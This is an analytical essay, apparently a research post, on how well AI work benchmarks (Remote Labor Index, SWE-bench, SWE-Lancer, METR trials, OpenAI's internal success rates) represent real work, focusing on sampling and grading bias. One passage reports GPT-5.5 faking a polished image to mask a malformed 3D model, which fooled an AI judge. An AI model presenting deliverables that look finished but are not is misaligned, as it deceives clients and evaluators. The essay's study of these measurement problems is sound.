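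The main evidence that the projects are representative is their length. Freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5, and the paper finds that this matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. That sample holds 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers, so a few busy people can have a large influence on it. The reported project times are often rounded, and they are missing for 16% of projects. The match is still useful evidence, because test builders have reasons to prefer short tasks, which are cheaper to run and grade, and this set shows no sign of that preference.

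The evidence on kinds of work is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the projects into software, research and writing, and everything else, and compared the shares with Upwork's. For Upwork, however, the model sorted only the category names, not the individual jobs, so "Blockchain, NFT & Cryptocurrency" counts as much as "Web Development" regardless of how many jobs each has. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the real mix of jobs has a larger share of software work.

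Gini and Galvani's sample of Italian districts was unrepresentative even though it matched the census on seven characteristics, and the Remote Labor Index has been shown to match on only one. Upwork presumably knows how many jobs its clients post in each category. A tester could use those counts to weight the 23 categories in the index by their real shares, but weighting can't make up for the 41 categories that have no projects.

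The freelance work that the test samples from has also changed. Most of the test's projects with a known date were at most five years old in 2025. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. If clients now give AI the jobs it does well, the jobs left for freelancers will be harder for AI than the ones in the test, and a fixed set of old projects cannot reflect that change.

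### Which exclusions help AI and which count against it

Mazeika and colleagues explain why they left out each kind of work, but they do not estimate how the exclusions affect the score. The last column below is a judgement based on what models were good and bad at in 2025.

| Excluded work | Reason | Probable effect on AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Content, business and marketing writing | AI could already do many of these projects | Lowers it |
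| Back-end, desktop and mobile programming | Evaluators cannot view the result in a web viewer | Lowers it |
| Project management and other teamwork | One freelancer cannot do the job alone | Raises it |
| Long, open-ended contracts | There is no single piece of work to grade | Raises it |
| Tutoring, customer service and other work with clients | The job needs conversation | Unclear |
| Search engine optimisation | Results take time to appear | Unclear |

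The first row is failure hunting applied to whole categories. Mazeika and colleagues say that writing projects "would not provide much information", and that they did not remove individual projects from other categories because a model had solved them. Leaving out writing could still have a large effect when scores are this low. If writing made up 10% of freelance jobs and AI passed 60% of them, a score of 2.5% on everything else would become 8.3% overall.

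The exclusion can also distort the trend. The best score on the index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, from 2.5% to 15.8%. If AI's success rate on writing had stayed at 60% throughout, the overall rate including writing would have risen by a factor of about two and a half, from 8.3% to 20.2%.

Programming is a similar case, since models were already fairly good at it. SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance coding jobs, covers some of the missing work. Work with clients is harder to judge. Tutoring or coaching takes weeks of conversation, which current agents may handle badly, but many companies already use AI to answer customers' routine questions.

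These gaps matter when people read the score as a forecast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, asks what will happen to online employment when the rate reaches 80%. Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI are more cautious. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, they expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more work and do less of it themselves, because the tasks are so self-contained.

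Cleaning individual projects probably helped AI too. Reviewers asked freelancers for missing materials until the brief and files contained everything the job needed, whereas in ordinary work a freelancer often has to ask for them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed instructions with the index's "real-world, underspecified" descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every brief must be complete. Brand and Burnham's reading, that both tests supply the necessary information and little else, seems more accurate.

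### Would a reasonable client accept it?

For each project, three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job, and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The team first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

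Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes per project on average and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. In 2025 such flaws were often easy to find, since about 18% of the deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One video, for example, lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% among GDPval's experts. Agreement was easier to reach here because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

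The audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every pass, and two co-authors regraded AI work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. Finding no errors in 50 projects is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. That rate would be negligible in most tests, but here it is more than twice the top score. Rechecking the passes could also only lower the scores, so the 2025 figures are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

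### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The scores below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, which fit a total of 240 projects, although according to the paper only the 230 unreleased projects count toward the scores.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
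| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. If we treat the projects as random draws, the 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for Manus and about 12% to 21% for Fable 5. The rise over the whole period is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but Opus 4.6's lead over Manus is four projects and could be due to chance. These scores predate Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models that now lead GDPval-AA.

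As with GDPval, the result depends on how the projects are weighted. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for the projects that Manus passed, out of $143,991 for the whole set. Manus passed mostly cheaper jobs, so its automation rate by value was 1.2%, half its rate by count.

The agents' setup changed along with the models. In 2025, sessions in the computer-use environment ended after an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, against a cap of $30. Brand and Burnham note that the environments had little relevant software and that programs such as Photoshop do not run on the agents' Linux system.

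The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a very different setup for July 2026. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor if the project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The Center also added a critic, a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

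It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the models alone. Extra software and time probably account for little of it, since the developers told Brand and Burnham that both were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%. The larger cap would not have helped in 2025 either, because agents spent so little of the smaller one. The critic is a more likely cause, since it turns extra money into revisions. The Center found that the critic improved results but did not publish by how much, or any older model's score with it, so much of Opus 4.8's rise to 8.3% could be due to the critic. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is clearer evidence of a better model, because both had the same tools and a critic, and the Center set their budgets so that most projects would finish within them.

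The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human pass rate of about 3% on four earlier agents. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times the human rates. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge that cannot use the 3D software will miss the malformed model. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GDPval-AA also relies on AI judges. If they overrate newer models in the same way, its ranking may be about right while the gaps between old and new models are too wide.

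### The 22 missing projects

The Center first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure Clark reported on 6 July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the team had finished. That score corresponds to 35 passes in 218 projects.

The other 22 results could put Fable 5's score anywhere from 14.6% (35 out of 240), if it had failed them all, to 23.8% (57 out of 240), if it had passed them all. These bounds require no assumptions about the missing projects, and the gap between them equals the missing share, 9.2%. The Decoder reports only the lower bound, which is enough to settle the ranking because it is well above Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

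A narrower estimate depends on why the results are missing. A government restriction is unrelated to project difficulty, but the order of the runs could still matter. If the team had left the longest or most awkward projects until last, the missing ones would differ from the rest. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the Center's statement that the 22 were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty. If so, the best guess for the full set is a rate of about 16%.

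By 29 July, the Center for AI Safety was reporting a pass rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). This matches 38 passes in 240 projects, so Fable 5 may have passed 3 of the 22 missing projects, close to its rate on the others. Regrading could also have produced the change, which the Center's revised July post does not explain.

Filtering removed far more projects before any model ran. Scale Labs says 240 of the original 550 remained. With 38 passes and 310 unknown results, the same calculation gives Fable 5 a rate between 6.9% and 63.3% on the original collection. Many of the discarded projects were unusable, so the true range is narrower, but the filtering still creates much more uncertainty than the government's restriction did.

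### Why GDPval gave 47.6% and the Remote Labor Index 2.5%

Windfall Trust presented the two 2025 results as a disagreement between OpenAI and the Center over how much remote work AI can automate. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the index, so the gap isn't explained by the top scores coming from different models (Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval and Manus on the index). Both tests count work as good as the human's as a success, so ties don't explain it either. By February 2026 the gap had widened, with GPT-5.2 reaching 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index, though at a lower effort setting.

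The median project in the index took a professional 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but in the Center's July results, success rates within the index were flat or rose slightly with the time a human had needed. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but the models still cannot do it, while they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. If the 2025 agents' success rates also did not fall with length, then length explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks, but those agents passed too few projects to tell.

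Grading errors explain some of the gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the index. If GDPval's experts choose wrongly about 18% of the time, as their rate of agreement suggests, GPT-5's 39% would fall to about 33% without those errors. On the index, the audit is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%. With both adjustments, the gap would still be about 25 percentage points.

The grading standards also differ. In GDPval's blind comparisons, a flawed report can win against a worse one. The index's evaluators know which work is the freelancer's, use it as the reference, and must also decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. The index's standard is probably stricter, but nobody has published grades for the same work under both standards, so the size of the effect on grades is unknown.

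The human work in the Remote Labor Index is probably easier for AI to match than the human work in GDPval, unless the freelancers sold the testers only their best pieces. OpenAI picked unusually successful professionals for GDPval, while the index's freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour.

The remaining cause, the kind of work, is likely the largest. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing that produces text or Office files, while the index mostly requires images, video, sound and 3D models, where AI is weaker. The 2025 agents' few successes fit this account. They included report writing, charts built from code, logos and simple audio editing. Failures were common in architecture and game development, where an agent has to look at its own work to find mistakes.

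The evidence cannot separate the effect of the kind of work from the effects of file types and software, because each kind of work comes with particular files and programs. An architecture project, for example, needs a 3D file and a program that can make one, and in 2025 the agents' programs were poor. Success rates by category would help, but neither the paper nor the July post gives them, and with about ten projects per category they would be imprecise. A better check would be to have GDPval's experts blindly grade the index's market research and data analysis projects, since these are the closest to GDPval's own reports and spreadsheets.

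## Tests built from real software work

The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of programming, yet software has better public records of finished work than almost any other field. Developers build a lot of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature describes it in an *issue*. A developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official version. GitHub holds records of millions of these real jobs, many with a description, a solution and a date. The records are close to a sampling frame for open-source work, but the best-known tests use only a small and unusual part of them.

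### How a code change becomes a test task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tasks, which comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that Pylint's diagram tool ignored type hints, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. A developer wrote a fix and automated tests for it, and the maintainers merged the pull request.

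Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. They then installed the software and ran the developer's tests, at least one of which had to fail without the fix and pass with it. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests call a function that exists only in the developer's fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Of Pylint's 3,848 pull requests, 57 became tasks. A model's patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the fix and breaks none that already passed.

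OpenAI later had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly selected SWE-bench tasks, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Three developers rated each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539.

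| Step | Tasks left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the 12 projects | 93,139 | |
| Merged, linked to an issue, with changes to tests | 11,407 | 12% |
| Software runs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 2,294 | 20% |
| Random selection for human review | 1,699 | 74% |
| No reviewer found a serious problem | about 539 | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93% |

The same kinds of filter discard even more when applied to GitHub as a whole. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests to build a large set of training tasks. Only 29% came with tests, and 2.7% had both tests and a linked issue. The remaining checks left 32,079 tasks, about one for every 920 pull requests. The method also requires each project to run in a single software container, so it misses systems that depend on several services or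 outside databases.

### Real tasks in an unrepresentative mix

None of these filters depends on whether a model can solve the task, so SWE-bench avoids failure hunting. Its tasks are also real jobs that somebody needed done. But the filters change each project's share of the tasks. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 18% of the 93,139 pull requests but 37% of the SWE-bench tasks. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, also supplies 18% of the pull requests, but only 8% of the tasks.

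*RealSWE*, a 2026 test built from two SWE-bench descendants, has a useful measure of this kind of concentration. If *p*ᵢ is the share of tasks from project *i*, *RealSWE* (2026) defines the effective number of projects as

*N* = 1 / Σ*p*ᵢ².

Twelve projects with equal shares would give 12. SWE-bench's actual shares give about 5.

The human review changed the mix again by removing long tasks more often than short ones. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the tasks they saw would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Such tasks make up 9% of Verified, or 45 tasks, even though OpenAI kept as many of them as it could. By these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the short ones. Reviewers probably have more chances to find a missing detail or an unfair test when the change is longer.

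OpenAI defends the review by arguing that it removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified, and average scores also rose among tasks of similar length. This second increase was clearest among the shorter tasks, which had the most data.

Because OpenAI published the time estimates, anyone can reweight the results to match the original mix of short and long tasks. A model that solves 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones would score 76% on Verified and 71% after weighting. However, the weighted score is reliable only if the 45 remaining long tasks resemble the hundreds that reviewers removed. Weighting also cannot account for changes without tests, which could not be selected and make up most pull requests on GitHub.

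The frame is also limited by its reliance on Python. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds 242 tasks from sessions in which people were already coding with AI. Of these tasks, 46% come from projects written mainly in TypeScript and only 7% from Python projects. This set has its own concentration problem, because two of its 61 projects supply 32% of the tasks.

Choosing tasks by their pass rate can distort estimates of cost as well as ability. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines the practice of running only tasks of medium difficulty because these best separate good agents from weak ones. On SWE-bench, this method understated the cost of a full run by 20%. It skipped the hardest tasks, which cost 1.7 times as much per attempt as the medium ones. Estimates from a separate uniform random sample were within 1% of the true cost on SWE-bench but 15% too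 low on another benchmark, SciCode.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The best score in the original SWE-bench paper was Claude 2's 1.96%. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI had announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

Many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In the Pylint task, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer had created as part of the fix and the issue never mentions. A model could therefore fix the diagrams perfectly and still fail. Both SWE-bench's filter against such tests and OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 had missed this flaw. In another task, from the mathematics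 library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The tests check all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

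OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble with, a form of failure hunting, so the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for Verified as a whole. But about 82 flawed tasks out of 500 means the overall rate is at least 16%, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Models already score 81%, so the test would have little left to measure.

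OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made from the same kind of record, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34%. For 9% of the tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete work pass. Another 25% had faults that should mostly make a task harder to pass. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. A score of 80.3% therefore means that models passed some of them, either by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements or because the reviewers were too severe.

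OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tests specifically for AI models. These tests could have clearer descriptions and fairer grading, but they would lose SWE-bench's main advantage as a sample, which is that the people who wrote its issues were not thinking about AI tests.

### SWE-Lancer and weighting by price

Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, built a test from software jobs on Upwork, the freelance marketplace also used for the Remote Labor Index. It has more than 1,400 tasks priced at a total of $1 million, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In the coding tasks, the model's work must pass tests that run the whole program, and experienced engineers checked these tests three times. In the management tasks, the model chooses between competing proposals and is marked correct if it picks the one the original manager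 chose.

The tasks in *SWE-Lancer* are real jobs with real prices, but they come from a very narrow sampling frame. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' separate implementation of the test, they are Upwork postings for a single project, the open-source code of the expense-management company Expensify. Results on them are therefore evidence about one company's code and hiring.

SWE-Lancer's best-known score is the money a model would have earned. The share of the total earned is Σ*c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the price of task *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 otherwise. Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* reports that the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over 40% of the $1 million.

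Inverse-probability weights correct for how a tester chose the tasks, while price weights change what the score estimates, from the share of jobs a model can do to the share of spending on those jobs. Suppose a company pays for 90 bug fixes at $100 each and 10 features at $5,000 each. A model that completes 60 fixes and one feature has done 61% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 19% of the spending. The first figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how often she can give the model a ticket, and the second to one planning a budget. Neither figure measures how much the company would save, since someone still has to check the work.

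Price weights also make the score less stable. Completing one more feature would raise the model's earnings from 19% to 27%. If *p*ᵢ in *RealSWE*'s formula is each job's share of the money, the effective number of jobs is about 14 rather than 100, so the estimate is roughly as imprecise as one from 14 equally priced jobs.

A total also mixes two abilities. The public part of SWE-Lancer has 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks. GPT-4o solved 8% of the coding tasks and 37% of the management tasks, where a blind guess is sometimes right. A combined score therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of task, and Inspect Evals reports the two scores separately.

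### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Automated tests check what a program does, while maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI agents, measured how much this difference matters on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one.

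METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them years before. Standards may have changed, and two maintainers can disagree about the same code. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

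Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or did not really fix the problem.

The 95 issues seem typical of Verified, since the five models' automated scores on them were close to their scores on all 500. The same models did much worse on the same issues under a fuller standard, so the gap came from the grading rather than the sample. The narrow grading rule also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that choosing the issues more carefully would not have revealed.

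The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. If they were a simple random sample, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%. The model with a raw score of 34% would then have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars omit this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, since in a check of 27 issues, the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

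METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a pull request include its own tests, which helped the models. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to grade patches by the maintainers' standard. According to *sudo L7* (2026), maintainers write criteria for correctness, tests, scope, style and code quality, and a patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero.

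### METR's trial with developers' own tasks

Most programmers use AI as an assistant and stay in charge of the work. Becker, Rush and colleagues studied this arrangement in a randomized trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for an average of five years.

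Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The developers had to define each issue before the coin flip, so they could not choose easier work after learning that they couldn't use AI.

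Issues took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. The result is now historical, since it concerns the tools of February to June 2025.

The coin flip made the comparison fair among the listed issues but did not make the lists representative. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to split large issues into pieces of two hours or less, and one developer said the tasks came "from the small end" of normal work. The lists also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which did not count as issues. Becker and colleagues also considered whether developers who rely heavily on AI had stayed away from the study. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant later said they were unlikely to join another such study.

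By the time of METR's follow-up study, developers' reluctance to work without AI had become a serious problem for sampling. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, now paid $50 an hour. Many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

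| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them in the follow-up | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the follow-up | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 2.2 hours each and the other two take 24 minutes each, so AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 18.4, a saving of 8%. If she holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the study includes only the other eight and finds that she takes 10% longer with AI. Using a coin flip to decide which tasks she does with AI doesn't prevent this error, because the coin flip applies only to the tasks she submits. Neither a larger sample nor weighting can correct it, because the withheld tasks had no chance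 of entering the study.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time AI saves. But developers with AI agents also take on different kinds of task. If AI does a job ten times faster, but nobody would have done the job without it, the hours saved exaggerate the value of the help.

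The size of the bias is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses assumed values for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of about 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speedups. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The change since early 2025 is consistent with this, but both new intervals include zero.

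METR decided that the design no longer worked and listed several alternatives. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which nobody could withhold, but these would no longer come from the developers' own lists. It could assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, though this would make it even harder to recruit people who depend on AI. It could also use observational data, such as records of the work people already delegate to AI, which would not require anyone to stop using AI.

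In May, METR (2026) published another alternative, a questionnaire. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A questionnaire can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but it depends on their judgement, and developers in the 2025 trial believed they had saved time when they had lost it. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

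### Benchmark tasks compared with banking software

Most paid programmers work on company software that never appears on GitHub, so it is hard to check how closely benchmark tasks resemble their work. In *Beyond Surface Metrics* (November 2026), Eun attempted such a comparison between 944 benchmark tasks, 731 of them from SWE-bench Pro, and 2,925 issues from Apache Fineract, an open-source system for running a bank. For each task and issue, Eun recorded which of 12 kinds of condition the finished work had to satisfy, such as calculating correctly, keeping events in the right order, or preserving old data.

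SWE-bench Pro tasks averaged more conditions than Fineract issues (2.47 against 1.78), but the benchmarks differed from Fineract in which conditions occurred together. Of the Fineract issues that involved the timing of events, 49% also involved calculations (254 of 520), compared with 6% of such tasks in the benchmarks (5 of 86). One Fineract issue, for example, concerns backdated changes to a loan. The software must recalculate the interest and payments from the earlier date but keep the number of instalments the same. With only five tasks that combine timing and calculation, these benchmarks provide almost no evidence of how well a model handles such work.

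Eun also paired benchmark tasks that had the same issue type and number of changed files, and a similar number of changed lines. In 57% of the pairs, the two tasks had no condition in common. A tester who balanced a benchmark only on size and type could therefore still get the mix of requirements badly wrong.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Eun coded all the benchmark tasks himself, and although scripts checked that his quotations were accurate, nobody else checked his judgements. He developed the 12 conditions partly from the Fineract issues, so they may describe banking software better than other kinds. Fineract is also a single project in a field where dates and interest naturally go together, and Eun warns that this difference in subject may explain the contrast. A comparison with several companies' private issue trackers, coded by at least two people, would be a much better test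 of whether the benchmarks misrepresent enterprise work.

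## Success rates on work that people actually delegate to AI

Users send AI companies private work that outside testers can't see, and the companies have records of it. A company can take last month's requests and count how many its AI completed. This avoids weak points of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because nobody has to write tasks, tidy the files or guess how common each kind of work is.

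But a task enters these records only if someone gave it to the AI, and people decide what to delegate partly by how well they expect the AI to do. METR's developers made a similar choice when they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The records therefore cover nearly all delegated work but are a biased sample of work in general. The bias also changes as the technology improves and people delegate different tasks.

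People also delegate work that AI does not do well. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and writing the request and checking the result takes half an hour. Delegating saves her time on average if the AI succeeds in more than one of every six attempts, so it can make sense to delegate tasks that the AI usually fails. If checking becomes quicker, tasks with a lower chance of success become worth delegating, and the AI's success rate on delegated work may fall even though the AI is no worse.

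### OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results as percentages, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention.

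| Estimated time for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an edition published in September, explains how the company had measured success until then. The tasks were requests to coding agents from people in its research organisation, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. The usage data covered most, but not all, of their work with agents. An AI agent serving as a classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a human was estimated to need, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and dropped any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

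Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. If 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents completed 46% of the other 70, the success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The true figure would probably be in the lower part of that range, because AI tends to do best on tasks with a clear outcome, such as repairing a program that crashes.

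Relying on an AI judge is another risk, since the one the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index overrated newer models. A similar error in OpenAI's classifier would exaggerate the rise since March. The time estimates are also uncertain, because no one timed humans doing the same tasks.

"Without human intervention" is a strict condition for success. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that 75% includes tasks, possibly many, that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. In its September edition, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, then they completed more than 26% in total, with or without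 help.

The measured rate also depends on the researchers' habits. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of researchers now average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Someone watching four agents has less time to correct each one. Some tasks that a researcher would once have helped with will now succeed without help, which raises the measured rate, and others will fail.

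### Monitoring training runs and writing inference code

Success rates also differ greatly by kind of work. OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Some of the 54-point gap surely reflects jaggedness, since watching for a known kind of fault is a narrower job than writing fast, reliable code for a large system. But the researchers may also have chosen what to delegate differently in the two cases. If they delegate nearly all their monitoring but use an agent for inference code mainly when they are stuck, the gap exaggerates the difference in ability. If they keep the hardest inference work for themselves, the gap understates it.

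Agents may also succeed more easily at monitoring. Most checks of a healthy training run should find nothing, so an agent that always reported "no problem" would usually be right. A better measure would count the real faults the agent caught and the false alarms it raised.

### When the rate changes and the model doesn't

Suppose a research team delegates 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones in a month. The agent completes 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 50%. The researchers grow tired of cleaning up failures, so the next month they delegate 50 easy tasks but only 10 hard ones. The agent's overall rate rises to 70%, even though its success rate on each kind of task is unchanged.

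The opposite can happen when researchers get a better agent. It completes 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so the researchers become more ambitious and give it 200 hard tasks. Its overall success rate is then back at 50%.

| Month | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| Same agent, fewer hard tasks | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 70% |
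| Better agent, more hard tasks | 45 of 50 | 80 of 200 | 50% |

Sorting tasks by how long they take a person, as OpenAI does, prevents some of this, because adding more eight-hour jobs can't lower the success rate for three-hour jobs. But two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so the mix of easy and hard tasks within a time band can still change. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

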